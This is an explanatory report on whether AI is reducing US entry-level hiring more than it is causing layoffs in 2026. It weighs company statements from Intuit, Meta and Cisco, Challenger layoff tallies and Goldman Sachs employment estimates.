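# The May 2026 expert view that AI weakens entry-level hiring more than it causes layoffs

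## What the experts told CBS News in May 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) can shrink an employer's staff through layoffs or through reduced hiring. *AI job cuts are rising*, which CBS News ran on about May 22, 2026, put forward the view that AI's larger effect on American workers may be weaker hiring, especially of people at the start of their careers.

The experts spoke to CBS News amid a run of layoffs. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, cut 17% of its staff that week, about 3,000 people. Meta, the owner of Facebook, began laying off 8,000 people on Wednesday, May 20. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had announced thousands of cuts the week before. CBS News presented all three as moving money or attention toward AI, which is roughly right, though the companies' own explanations are more complicated.

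### What the three companies announced

Intuit is the weakest example of layoffs caused by AI. In *Architecting Intuit for a new chapter of growth*, its chief executive, Goodarzi (2026), gave staff reasons that had little to do with automation: too many layers of management, too many coordination roles, office closures in Reno and Woodland Hills, and duplicate jobs left over from merging TurboTax with Credit Karma, its personal finance service. When analysts pressed him about AI the same day, he answered, "None of it had to do with AI," and denied any plan to automate the departing workers' tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026).

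(One can doubt a chief executive on this point. On the same call he said Intuit could fund its growth businesses well because of "the productivity we see internally", without saying where that productivity came from. But an AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI now does the work. Intuit's executives went out of their way not to name it.)

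Meta did link its layoffs to its spending on AI. Its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff in April that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making", Ruwitch (2026) reported for the radio network NPR in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*. Meta expected its capital spending to rise from $72 billion in 2025 to between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*. Its revenue had just grown 33% in a year, so falling sales can't explain the layoffs.

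Gale also wrote in the memo that Meta would not fill 6,000 open roles it had planned to fill. CBS News left out this detail, which bears on the hiring argument more directly than the layoffs do. Together, the 8,000 layoffs and 6,000 unfilled roles removed 14,000 positions from Meta's plans, 43% of them through cancelled hiring.

Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, announced that the company would cut fewer than 4,000 jobs, under 5% of its staff, in the same email that reported record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion. He wrote that Cisco would invest more in silicon, optics, security and "our employees' use of AI across the company". CBS News quoted only the part about employees' use of AI. CFO Dive (2026), a trade publication for finance executives, reported that Cisco's finance chief, Mark Patterson, told analysts the company was realigning its resources and that this "was really not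 a savings-driven restructure".

No executive said in these statements that AI would do the work of the people leaving. Readers who took the week's layoffs as a measure of how many workers AI had replaced were assuming something the employers had not claimed.

### The people quoted

CBS News quoted four experts and two tech workers. Only one of them said outright that AI weakens entry-level hiring more than it causes layoffs.

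Daniel Keum, then an associate professor of management at Columbia Business School, told CBS News that "the main channel tends to be reduced hiring, especially reduced hiring of junior workers." He added that senior staff are much harder to replace. Keum, who moved to Singapore in July 2026, focuses his research on layoffs. His staff biography, the National University of Singapore's *Daniel Keum*, describes work on the legal and psychological barriers to layoffs and how they shape firms' response to new technology. His CV, Keum (2026), lists a 2024 article on the "moral cost" of layoffs, written with Stephan Meier, and an unpublished paper on whether automation erodes relations between firms and employees. Because he studies why managers hesitate to fire people, he has good reason to look for a new technology's effects in hiring. But CBS News cited no study or figure of his for the claim,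 and it attributed the more general version to "some economists" it did not name.

Others share Keum's view. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites human resources executives who see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and in hires that companies avoid. Their testimony has some value because they run hiring, but they are describing their own decisions and have not measured the effect across the economy.

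Greg Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, was more doubtful. He saw companies trimming labor costs while their AI spending grew very fast, and was "not entirely sure this is a replacement situation". He acknowledged that AI was displacing some workers, but not on a massive scale. He also said investors react better to layoffs when a company attributes them to AI. Clarence Lee, a tech entrepreneur and professor at Cornell's SC Johnson College of Business, similarly said that AI lets a company turn a complicated set of reasons for layoffs into one simple message.

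Ken Matos, an organizational psychologist and director of insights at the hiring platform HiBob, said companies were moving "labor dollars into tech investment", and he expected hiring to recover after they had made the big purchases. But he worried about people caught in the transition, since the new jobs may require skills that the old ones didn't.

Andrew Tran, a 40-year-old product designer whom Meta had just laid off, did not believe AI had directly replaced him. He thought companies should retrain people before dismissing them. Dan Freedman, a Google software engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, saw a link between the layoffs and the push to adopt AI, but he didn't think the technology was replacing workers "one for one."

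The experts contradict each other less than it might seem. Daco was talking about layoffs and Keum mainly about hiring, and they could both be right that AI has so far put few people out of a job they already held. But the experts explain the weaker hiring differently. In Keum's account, AI does work that the firm would otherwise pay a person to do, and junior work is the easiest to hand over. Matos said that money had gone to technology, which left less for people. CBS News mentioned another possibility, that some companies are putting off recruitment while they work out how many people they will need. All three lead to fewer hires this year. A firm that is short of cash or undecided might start hiring again once its position changes, but a firm that has found a cheaper way to get junior work done has no such reason to.

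The article relied on four figures:

- The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 50,000 announced job cuts in 2026 that companies linked to AI, about 17% of roughly 300,000 cuts in all.
- Boston Consulting Group projected that up to 15% of U.S. jobs could disappear over the next five years.
- Goldman Sachs estimated that over the past year AI had lowered monthly payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.
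- Daco put the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services at about 10% (a broader Census Bureau question, in use since November 2025, gives about 20%, according to SIEPR).

These are, in order, a tally of announcements, a forecast, an economic estimate and a rate of adoption. None is a count of junior hires, so the article's central claim rested on the judgment of Keum and the unnamed economists. Goldman's estimate was the closest thing to a measurement.

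### How a firm shrinks without a layoff

The claim depends on a piece of accounting that is simple but easy to lose track of. Over any period,

change in employment = hires − separations

where separations are all the people who leave: those who quit, those who retire and those whom the employer lays off. Even a firm with a perfectly stable headcount is always losing people and replacing them. Economists call the replacements backfill hires, a term that Lee Tucker uses in *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on early-career hiring.

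Take a firm of 1,000 people that loses 120 a year to resignations and retirements. Here are three things it might do.

| What the firm does | Quits and retirements | Layoffs | Hires | Staff after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces everyone who leaves | 120 | 0 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Replaces only 70 of them | 120 | 0 | 70 | 950 |
| Replaces all 120, but lays off 50 others | 120 | 50 | 120 | 950 |

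The firm that replaces only 70 people shrinks by 5%, just as much as the firm that lays off 50, but it dismisses nobody. Reducing staff by not replacing people who leave is called attrition.

Who bears the loss depends on how the firm cuts jobs. If it lays off 50 people, those 50 lose their jobs, and outsiders find as many openings as before. If it shrinks by attrition, everyone inside keeps their job, but openings fall from 120 to 70. Hardly anyone inside would notice the 5% drop in headcount, while applicants would find 42% fewer openings.

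It can look worse still to beginners. Suppose that 60 of the usual 120 hires go to people just out of college, and that the firm protects its experienced hiring and takes the whole cut from the junior half. It then hires 10 beginners where it used to hire 60. (These numbers are invented. Whether firms really do protect experienced hiring is an empirical question.)

Weak hiring hurts anyone looking for a job, including Tran. Everyone starting out is looking, while most experienced workers aren't in any given year. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* describes new workers as people who "rely on initial hiring to enter the labor market". Aging also affects any statistic that defines young workers by age. In a group aged 22 to 25, roughly a quarter turn 26 each year and drop out of the count, even if they keep their jobs. Only new hires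 replace them, so a hiring freeze would empty the group in about four years even if no one were dismissed.

Layoffs are also better documented than jobs that are never filled. Intuit expected its restructuring to result in charges of $300 million to $340 million, according to CFO Dive (2026). CRN's *Cisco To Cut Nearly 4,000 Jobs In Restructuring Push Around AI, Security* reported that Cisco disclosed up to $1 billion in severance and other costs in a regulatory filing. Laid-off employees receive notices, and some of them talk to reporters. An employer that lets a vacancy lapse owes no severance and has nobody to notify. Meta's 6,000 open roles are a rare exception, known because the company mentioned them in a memo about layoffs.

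Attrition is slow, however, so companies that want to shrink quickly still need layoffs. With 120 departures a year, the firm in the example would have to hire nobody for about a year and a half to shrink by 17%, as Intuit did in a day. A company can also hire less without shrinking, by cancelling posts it had planned to add.

Goldman's figure alone can't show whether AI is reducing hiring or increasing layoffs, which is the distinction the experts are making. Payroll growth is hires minus separations, summed over all employers. If AI lowers it by 16,000 jobs a month, the reduction could come from 16,000 fewer hires, 16,000 more layoffs or some mixture.

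### Who counts as junior, and what "exposure" means

CBS News used "junior", "entry-level" and "younger" more or less interchangeably. An entry-level or junior worker is someone at the start of a career, but researchers have to identify these workers from the data they have. Many use age, with some payroll studies covering workers aged 22 to 25 and others covering those under 30. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York follows college-educated workers aged 22 to 27, whose unemployment rate reached 5.6% in March 2026, according to Herald Business' *AI expansion slashes entry-level hiring*. Other researchers use job titles. These groups only partly overlap. A 24-year-old may already have six years of warehouse experience. Age-based measures also miss older beginners, such as a 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer.

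Researchers also use the term "AI exposure" for a score of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with. They typically rank occupations by this score and compare the most exposed with the least. SIEPR divides workers into five groups by exposure and finds that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed between 2022 and 2026, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. This is evidence against large AI-driven job losses among workers as a whole, but it provides little evidence about beginners, who make up a small part of each group.

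Exposure scores also measure what AI could do, so a high score doesn't mean that any particular employer uses it. The scores don't distinguish substitution from augmentation, in which AI makes a worker more productive but the firm still needs the worker. A customer service agent whose software drafts replies can have the same score as one whose employer has stopped recruiting agents.

### What has to be true

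The view that CBS News reported is really several claims, and someone could accept one and reject the next.

1. Layoffs are the smaller part of AI's effect on employment. This needs a count of the layoffs that AI really causes, and an estimate of the whole effect to set it against.
2. Junior workers are easier to do without than senior ones. AI has to be better at the work beginners do, or firms have to find it easier to forgo a beginner for some other reason.
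3. The change happens in hiring. If employment of young workers falls because more of them quit or lose their jobs, the numbers look the same from a distance and the claim is wrong.
4. AI is the cause. CBS News itself listed tariffs, geopolitical tension and general economic uncertainty as pressures that could be holding back hiring, and any of them could produce a bad year for beginners with no help from AI.

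## What counts of AI layoffs measure

The CBS News article's figure of nearly 50,000 AI job cuts came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it publishes a tally of the job cuts that US employers have announced, and since 2023 AI has been one of the reasons it tracks. The tally is based on what employers say about their cuts, so it isn't a count of the jobs AI has taken over.

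### How Challenger compiles the tally

Challenger collects layoff announcements and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. In its notes on the series, the exchange operator CME Group (2026) traces the data to mass-layoff records held by state labor departments and advises caution. The tally doesn't separate cuts due next month from cuts due years away, and it leaves out jobs eliminated in small batches. It also mixes layoffs with attrition. If a company announces 2,000 job cuts and makes them by not replacing people who leave, Challenger's total rises by 2,000 even though nobody loses a job. Some of what the press calls AI layoffs may therefore be the reduced hiring Keum described.

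The total doesn't fall when an employer reverses layoffs, either. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) lists 5,656 rescinded layoffs and attempted rehires at eight government agencies, all as hiring plans. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune (2026) about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to lift their share price and never carried out.

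The counts rely on the reasons employers give for job cuts. Kiernan Green, in HRD America's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), cautioned that the count is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. The categories, which include AI, economic conditions, cost-cutting, closings, restructuring and voluntary buyouts, also overlap, because some are motives and others are ways of cutting jobs. For example, a company that closes an office to pay for computer chips could truthfully cite AI, cost-cutting or a closing.

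### How big the numbers are

Employers announced 300,749 job cuts through April 2026 and named AI as the reason for 49,135 of them, or 16%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). (CBS News wrote "roughly 17%", perhaps because it divided the rounded figures, 50,000 and 300,000.) In April alone, employers named AI for 21,490 of 83,387 cuts, or 26%, more than for any other reason.

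Most layoffs never appear in this tally. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates all layoffs, announced or not, through its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which asks a sample of employers how many people they dismissed each month. In 2025 the total was about 1.7 million a month. April's AI-attributed cuts are equal to about 1.3% of that figure, and all the cuts Challenger counted in April are equal to about 5%. AI was the leading reason for the cuts Challenger counted, but nobody has recorded reasons for the rest. Applying the 26% to those other layoffs would be a mistake, because the employers that announce layoffs are large ones, which use AI more than small ones do.

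Layoffs in professional and business services rose by 150,000 in March from a year earlier, according to official data cited by Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, in CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026). That is about ten times the 15,341 cuts that employers in the whole economy attributed to AI that month, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). Either employers name AI in only a small fraction of the cuts it causes, or most of the rise had other causes. The sector includes temp agencies and cleaning contractors as well as lawyers and programmers, and the figure covers only one month, so it is weak evidence that AI causes more layoffs than employers report.

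### The swings during 2026

Here is the series for the year so far. Each row that covers two months is the difference between two of Challenger's running totals.

| 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 79,278 | 32% |
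| August and September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| Total | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The monthly count of AI layoffs hit a record high in May, the month of the CBS News article. It had fallen 97% by October, then rose more than sixteenfold in November.

The count of AI layoffs collapsed and then recovered, but the amount of work that AI does for American companies can't have moved like that. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that the share of US establishments using AI had risen only 0.4 percentage points in the latest reading, to 25%. The count depends heavily on a few large employers, on when they announce layoffs and on which reason they give. A single announcement the size of Cisco's, attributed to AI, would have roughly quadrupled October's figure.

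November looks like an example of this. The financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reported that most of the month's AI-attributed cuts came from outside the technology industry. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason, so at least two-thirds of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI must have come from elsewhere. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans.

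One of those plans probably accounts for much of the jump. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) reported 16,807 cuts in consumer products for the month, the industry's highest since at least 2012. She also reported 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger doesn't publish company-level entries, but these figures are consistent with it counting the whole plan in November, when the company announced it. If so, a good part of November's "AI layoffs" are jobs that people still hold, and some may disappear through retirement.

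The annual total still has some value. Employers cited AI for about two and a half times as many cuts as in the first eleven months of 2025, too large an increase for one or two announcements to explain. But the monthly figures vary far too much to show whether AI's effect is growing or fading. For example, someone judging the trend from October would have concluded that it was nearly over.

### Three meanings of an AI layoff

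An employer that blames a job cut on AI could mean that AI now does the work, or that it needs the salary money to pay for AI. It could also be citing AI as a respectable reason for a cut it wanted to make anyway. Challenger's tally counts all three in the same category.

There is little evidence that AI is doing the work of the people laid off. The research firm Forrester, quoted in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, found that many companies announcing AI layoffs have no "mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles". ("AI washing" means blaming AI for cuts that have other causes.) Built In also cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. These executives may be sincere, but they cut jobs based on a forecast, and if it is wrong they will need people again.

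(In the same survey another 29% said they were hiring fewer people. That is fewer than said they had cut staff, which sits awkwardly with the view that hiring is the main channel. It's a count of executives, though, and a company that trims five posts weighs as much in it as one that cancels 6,000 openings.)

The three companies in the CBS News article show how hard it is to sort real cases.

Intuit's chief executive also made his denial on CNBC's *Mad Money*, according to eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech’s AI Restructuring Wave* (2026). But Goodarzi told staff that the company was shifting resources toward three priorities, including its AI platform.

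In 2024, however, he had explained Intuit's cut of 1,800 jobs as part of a move to invest more in generative AI, Fortune (2024) reported. Intuit planned to hire about as many people as it dismissed, which would keep headcount about the same. A tally of stated reasons would tend to attribute the 2024 cut to AI but not the much larger 2026 cut.

Meta is the clearest case of a company cutting jobs to pay for AI, because its own memo linked the two. Meta also moved more than 7,000 employees to an AI project, according to Business Today (2026). AI increased Meta's demand for some staff while reducing the money available for others.

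Cisco is harder to classify. TechSpot (2026) reported that its chief executive said the company was investing in AI infrastructure to avoid being left behind, but its finance chief denied that the aim was to save money. Cisco sells networking equipment to the data centers that run AI, so AI is a market for the company as much as a tool for its employees. Moving payroll from slow-growing products to fast-growing ones has little to do with automation.

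Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". He's right about Meta, and there is some wider evidence for his view. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, reviewed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. He wrote in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that some companies began laying people off before they spent on AI, to free up the capital.

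This reply doesn't show that AI is automating jobs, however, because any expensive project can draw money away from payroll. If a carmaker dismissed office staff to pay for a new factory, nobody would say that the factory had automated their jobs. A shortage of money also doesn't explain why beginners in particular should suffer, since a company saves more by cutting one senior engineer than one junior. If AI spending hurts beginners, that is probably because cancelling a hire is cheaper and draws less attention than dismissing somebody.

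### Whether investors reward the AI explanation

Daco and Lee gave CBS News a reason to distrust the causes companies cite for layoffs. Investors may take layoffs as a sign that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people. If the company says the layoffs are part of an AI strategy, it can instead present itself as becoming more efficient. Companies can easily make this claim, and outsiders can hardly check it.

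The consulting firm Oxford Economics similarly suspected in January 2026 that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause was something like past over-hiring, Fortune (2026) reported. Its evidence was mostly that AI accounted for a small share of cuts. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers attributed 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. These figures show that AI was a minor stated reason, but they don't show that the employers who gave it were lying. If anything, they count against the idea that companies can't resist blaming AI, because employers openly attributed more than four times as many cuts to bad conditions.

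More suggestive evidence comes from the first eleven months of 2026, when employers attributed about 155,000 cuts to market and economic conditions (130,531 through October, plus a third of November's total). That was roughly 90,000 fewer than the year before, while cuts attributed to AI rose by about 87,000. The totals would look like this if companies had simply swapped one explanation for the other, or if business conditions had improved while AI began to eliminate more jobs. Telling the two apart would take data that follow individual companies from one year to the next.

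Share prices are a more direct test of whether the story works, and on the whole the results are unfavorable. CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By May 15, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, down about 25% on average, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). This is weak evidence, because 13 out of 23 is close to what chance would produce, the 25% average excludes the ten companies that didn't fall, and a share price can drop over several months for reasons unrelated to a layoff.

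Ma's study is better because it looked at how the market reacted to the announcements themselves. The average return was close to zero, and more than half of the individual returns were negative or near zero. There were exceptions, such as Block, a financial technology company whose shares jumped when it said it would cut staff because of AI.

An average share-price reaction of zero still doesn't refute Daco's claim that investors take layoffs better when a company blames AI than when it blames weak demand. If ordinary layoffs push a share price down, as he assumes, then no reaction is an improvement. The research Cappelli described rests on the opposite assumption, that share prices rise after job cuts, which would make zero a worse reaction than usual. Settling the question would require comparing similar layoffs at similar companies, some explained by AI and some not, and neither Ma's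 average nor CNBC's list does that.

Intuit denied that AI was behind its decision to cut 17% of its staff, and the next day its shares fell 20%, their worst day since 2003, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Intuit Sees Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Layoffs*. Intuit is an imperfect comparison because it reported its results at the same time, and investors were also reacting to lower TurboTax volumes and softer guidance, according to Webull's *Intuit Stock Cracks After Layoffs, TurboTax Warning*. An analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI thought the weakness would reopen a debate over whether AI was hurting Intuit's business. That suggests a limit to Daco's argument, since a company whose customers might start doing their taxes with a chatbot has little to gain from mentioning AI when it announces layoffs.

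Ma found that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to raise their company's value. That belief would give them a motive to attribute cuts to AI even when investors don't react. Daco's account of the motive is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown how many of the 142,393 cuts it explains.

### What the tally misses

Goldman Sachs keeps a similar count. Its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs put AI-attributed layoffs at 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, Lichtenberg reported. Challenger's total through October works out to about 193,000, which is fairly close. Neither count includes companies that freeze hiring or let a team shrink without announcing it.

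Both counts are also gross figures, which add up the jobs companies say they will cut without subtracting the jobs the same companies fill. In May, technology had both the most announced cuts and the largest hiring plans of any industry, according to Entrepreneur's *US Tech Layoffs Hit a Two-Year High in May* (2026).

The tally can't serve as an upper or lower limit on the layoffs AI has caused. It includes cuts for which AI was only an excuse, cuts made because the company needed the money, and cuts that never happened. It also misses companies that replaced people with software but kept quiet about it or were too small for anyone to notice.

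The count does give a rough sense of proportion. Employers named AI as a reason for 54,836 cuts in all of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), and for 49,135 in the first four months of 2026. The twelve months to April 2026 therefore can't have averaged more than about 8,700 a month. Goldman estimated that AI had slowed payroll growth by 16,000 jobs a month, and 8,700 is a little over half of that. If employers made all of those cuts and AI took over the work, layoffs would be about as important as hiring, and Keum's claim that hiring is the main channel would be harder to defend. The claim is much stronger if employers made many of the cuts for financial reasons, as Meta did. How much stronger also depends on whether Goldman's estimate is right.

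## Goldman Sachs's estimate of 16,000 fewer jobs a month

Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI's net effect on all US employment was 16,000 fewer jobs a month. That figure reflects layoffs as well as hiring, and jobs that AI added as well as jobs it removed. CBS News introduced it right after pointing out that weak hiring draws less attention than layoffs, so readers would naturally have thought the 16,000 were jobs that employers never filled.

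### How Peng's team built the estimate

Goldman's economists had already looked for an effect across the whole economy without finding one. In August 2025 Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong reported no significant correlation between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment, layoff rates or the rate at which job seekers find work, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that in December their colleague Ronnie Walker still saw no proven link across the economy, although companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had sharply cut job openings.

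Peng's team got a different result by separating exposed jobs that AI is likely to help from those it is likely to replace. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) compares customer service representatives with interior designers. Both occupations are exposed to AI, but designers have more unstructured tasks and more often need to be on site, so AI is more likely to help them than to replace them. If AI reduces employment in call centers and raises it in design studios, a study that scores both as "exposed" could find no effect.

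The team started with the displacement score for each occupation that Goldman had used in earlier work. In 2025, Briggs and Dong had assessed more than 800 occupations by how repetitive the tasks were, how they connected, how serious an AI error would be, and how much the exposed tasks were worth compared with the going wage. The team then added a complementarity index from economists at the International Monetary Fund. The index measures how far AI can automate some of a job's tasks while a person still supplies the judgment, creativity and social skills.

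The team used both scores to rank occupations by how likely AI was to replace people or to assist them. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors had the highest risk of substitution. Education workers, judges and construction managers had the most potential for augmentation.

The last step was a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. In simplified form, a regression of this kind looks like this:

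employment growth = a + b × substitution score + c × augmentation score + other influences

If b is negative, employment has grown more slowly in occupations where AI can more easily replace people. Goldman's national jobs figure comes from multiplying b by each occupation's score and number of workers and adding up the results, not from counting people whom AI had replaced.

### The result and its size

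Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reports that substitution removed about 25,000 jobs a month over the past year and augmentation added about 9,000. The net loss is the 16,000 jobs a month that CBS News cited.

Goldman's estimate of 16,000 fewer jobs a month is consistent with its estimate of a 0.1-point rise in the unemployment rate. Over a year, the missing jobs add up to 192,000, or about 0.11% of the US labor force of roughly 170 million people. This assumes that each missing job leaves one more person unemployed. If some of those people stop looking for work, the unemployment rate rises by less. Both estimates come from the same analysis, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

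This effect is tiny compared with normal monthly hiring and layoffs. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If all 16,000 jobs were lost through reduced hiring, a month's hiring would fall by about 0.3%. AI may well be hurting particular groups of applicants, but by Goldman's estimate it can't be the main reason overall American hiring is weak.

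### Why the true total is probably smaller

Goldman thought its estimate of 16,000 was probably too high. Peng wrote that the estimates don't fully capture hiring for data center construction, or the extra demand for workers as AI makes the economy more productive and people richer.

The problem is hard to avoid when economists compare occupations with one another. Take two occupations of 1,000 people, each of which would have grown by 20 without AI. Suppose that AI leads employers in one of them to hire 10 fewer people, and that those 10 find work in the other. The exposed occupation now grows by 10 and the unexposed one by 30. An economist who compares them sees a gap of 20 jobs and may conclude that AI has destroyed 20, when total employment hasn't changed. (These numbers are invented.)

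Data centers could distort the estimate in the same way. AI can't easily replace electricians, so they belong to the group that exposed occupations are compared with. When technology companies hire thousands of electricians to wire data centers, that group grows faster, and exposed occupations look worse by comparison.

Goldman has tried to measure the construction boom separately. In June 2026 it estimated that the boom had added 212,000 jobs since 2022 and was adding about 9,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*). Six months later the total was 319,000, an increase of nearly 18,000 a month. Either construction sped up a great deal or Goldman revised its earlier figures.

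The 16,000 and 18,000 figures cover different periods and come from different methods, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI now creates jobs overall. As Lichtenberg noted, the 319,000 is an estimate of how far data-center-related construction has outpaced the broader trend in construction employment. It can rise when an electrician leaves housebuilding for a data center, which adds no job to the economy.

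A construction boom could offset the entire national job loss without helping a graduate who wants a first job in marketing, so the offset matters less for the claim about junior workers. Most of the work is also temporary. The American Edge Project, a technology-industry advocacy group, expects data centers to generate about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 permanent ones.

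### The 11,000 figure and later reports

In June, Lichtenberg presented Goldman's newest estimate, 11,000 fewer jobs a month, as an update of the 16,000 and attributed the improvement to data center construction. But subtracting 9,000 construction jobs from 16,000 leaves 7,000, not 11,000.

More likely, the 11,000 covers a group of industries. 卜, in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described it as the net monthly fall in employment in industries where AI already has established uses. Lichtenberg also placed it "in AI-affected industries" when he returned to the subject in December. According to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026), Briggs said on a Goldman podcast that industries such as technology, consulting and graphic design were losing 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, which is consistent with this reading.

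So the move from 16,000 to 11,000 isn't good evidence that AI's effect shrank by a third in two months. If the narrower figure is simply the fall in those industries' employment, as described, it includes job losses from every cause, not just AI. Briggs and Dong acknowledged in 2025 that some of the weakness in technology was a correction after over-hiring during the pandemic.

In August Goldman extended the analysis to other countries. Employment in American call centers was 39% below its earlier growth trend, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*. The shortfall was 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. Employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting had also fallen well below trend. But the economists concluded that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

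That description may already be out of date. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that a Goldman memo from late October reported effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. In the December edition of Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker, a regular report on how businesses use AI, Dong and Briggs found that parts of the economy with higher AI adoption had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. The relationship was statistically significant, unlike the correlations they tested in 2025.

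This makes it harder to dismiss Peng's result as a product of one unusual way of scoring occupations. It doesn't establish the cause, since computing and publishing, the industries that use AI most, could also be weak for other reasons. It also doesn't provide a better estimate than 16,000 for the whole economy.

### Fewer hires or more layoffs

Peng's published result doesn't separate fewer hires from more layoffs, but one might try to find the hiring effect by subtraction. The estimate appeared in early April 2026, so the year it covers ended no later than March. That end date lowers the upper limit on AI-attributed cuts from 8,700 a month to about 6,900. Subtracting this from 16,000 leaves about 9,100, which looks like the number of hires lost each month.

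Subtracting Challenger's tally of job cuts from Goldman's 16,000 does not measure the jobs lost to weaker hiring. The 16,000 is a net figure, the 25,000 jobs lost to substitution minus the 9,000 added by augmentation, whereas Challenger's tally counts only cuts. Subtracting the tally from the 25,000 instead would leave 18,100, twice as many. The tally also includes cuts that employers have only planned and cuts they made to pay for AI. A worker who is laid off in March and finds another job in April also stays in the tally, even though total employment has recovered.

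Another argument for the hiring channel is that layoffs are rare. Goldman's economists wrote in November that the layoff rate had "remained historically low" in 2026 despite fears of an AI-driven wave. A low rate rules out a wave, but it doesn't rule out 16,000 extra layoffs a month. Those would raise the monthly total by only about 1%, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation.

Job openings are better evidence, because an opening is a step toward a hire. In May Peng and Walker found that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI substitution had 12% fewer openings, relative to its 2019 average, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The U.S. labor market is healthier now than when ChatGPT launched*. If exposure scores follow a bell curve, an occupation one standard deviation above average is more exposed than about five in six of the others. The pattern was strongest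 for computer and information workers, sales representatives and office supervisors.

Fewer openings don't always mean fewer hires. Peng and Walker pointed out that many of the occupations most open to substitution by AI were badly short of workers when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. An employer that withdraws a job advertisement nobody was answering hires as many people as before. Goldman could therefore argue that AI had so far helped to balance the supply of workers with demand.

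On the same day, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a conclusion less favorable to Goldman. They found little link between overall AI exposure and falling job postings, and that postings for highly exposed roles had begun to drop before ChatGPT's release. Goldman can answer the first finding fairly well, since the New York Fed used a single exposure score that mixes substitution with augmentation. But separating the two doesn't address the timing of the decline. Peng and Walker compared openings with 2019, so their 12% figure includes any decline between then and ChatGPT's release.

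On balance, Goldman's work on job openings gives Keum's view some support, which the 16,000 estimate can't. But Goldman doesn't expect slower hiring to remain the main way AI reduces employment. In its long-run forecast, AI displaces up to 9% of workers and slower hiring lowers employment by another 3%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

### What Goldman found about young workers

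Peng's note also contained evidence about entry-level workers that CBS News didn't use, though it bears more directly on the article's claim than the 16,000 figure does. Peng compared the unemployment rates of workers under 30, classed in the note as entry-level, and workers aged 31 to 50. In the occupations most exposed to AI substitution, the gap between the two rates had widened sharply from its pre-pandemic average.

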